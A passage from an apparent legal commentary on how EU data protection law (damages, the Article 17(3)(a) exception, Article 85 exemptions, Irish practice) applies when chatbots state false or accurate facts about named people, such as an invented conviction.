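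The sums are likely to be small. The CJEU insists that compensation must make good the damage, not punish, and it accepted in 2024 that an apology can sometimes be enough. In a case about data that strangers had copied from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about 100 euros for the mere loss of control over the data. A false accusation of murder should lead to a considerably larger award. But few people would sue an AI company for a few thousand euros, and compensation will put real pressure on companies only if many people claim it.

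### Whether freedom of expression protects machine-generated text

A chatbot company might invoke the exception in Article 17(3)(a) to resist erasure. The exception protects freedom of information as well as freedom of expression, so it could apply even if, as Häuselmann and Custers suspect, freedom of expression does not cover a machine's inferences. Users have a right to receive information whoever or whatever composed it. If a chatbot correctly reports that a minister has a conviction for bribery, the public has an interest in knowing this whether or not the chatbot has beliefs.

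Irish practice shows how strong that interest can be. According to Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Irish regulator dismissed 53 complaints in 2025, some because freedom of expression and journalism outweighed the request for erasure. Many of these concerned newspaper reports of criminal convictions. The provider of a chatbot that accurately summarises such a report and links to it could make a similar argument, at least while the conviction is recent and the public still has reason to know about it.

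Under *TU and RE*, the exception does not cover content that is false in more than a minor part, so it does not cover the invented conviction, which is entirely false. Evaluations and one-sided accounts are harder cases, and for those Anna would rely on an objection. A company could argue that its users want a frank description of people in public life, which is a respectable argument for a minister but a much weaker one for a court interpreter.

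Article 85 requires member states to provide exemptions for journalism and for academic, artistic and literary expression. The CJEU reads journalism broadly, as the disclosure of information, opinions or ideas to the public. A post that Grok publishes on X is disclosure to the public, but an answer to one user may not be. Irish law, which matters because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin, exempts expression in general, but only where complying with the GDPR would be incompatible with freedom of expression and information. Deleting a statement about a crime that never happened is not incompatible with that freedom.

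The protection is strongest when a person uses the chatbot to express something of their own. A novelist who has a model draft a satirical scene about a minister is using the software as a tool to exercise her artistic freedom. The same goes for a journalist who asks for a draft and checks it. If the journalist publishes an invented conviction without checking, the exemption may still apply to the article, depending on national law. That would not necessarily allow the company to keep producing the false claim for other users.
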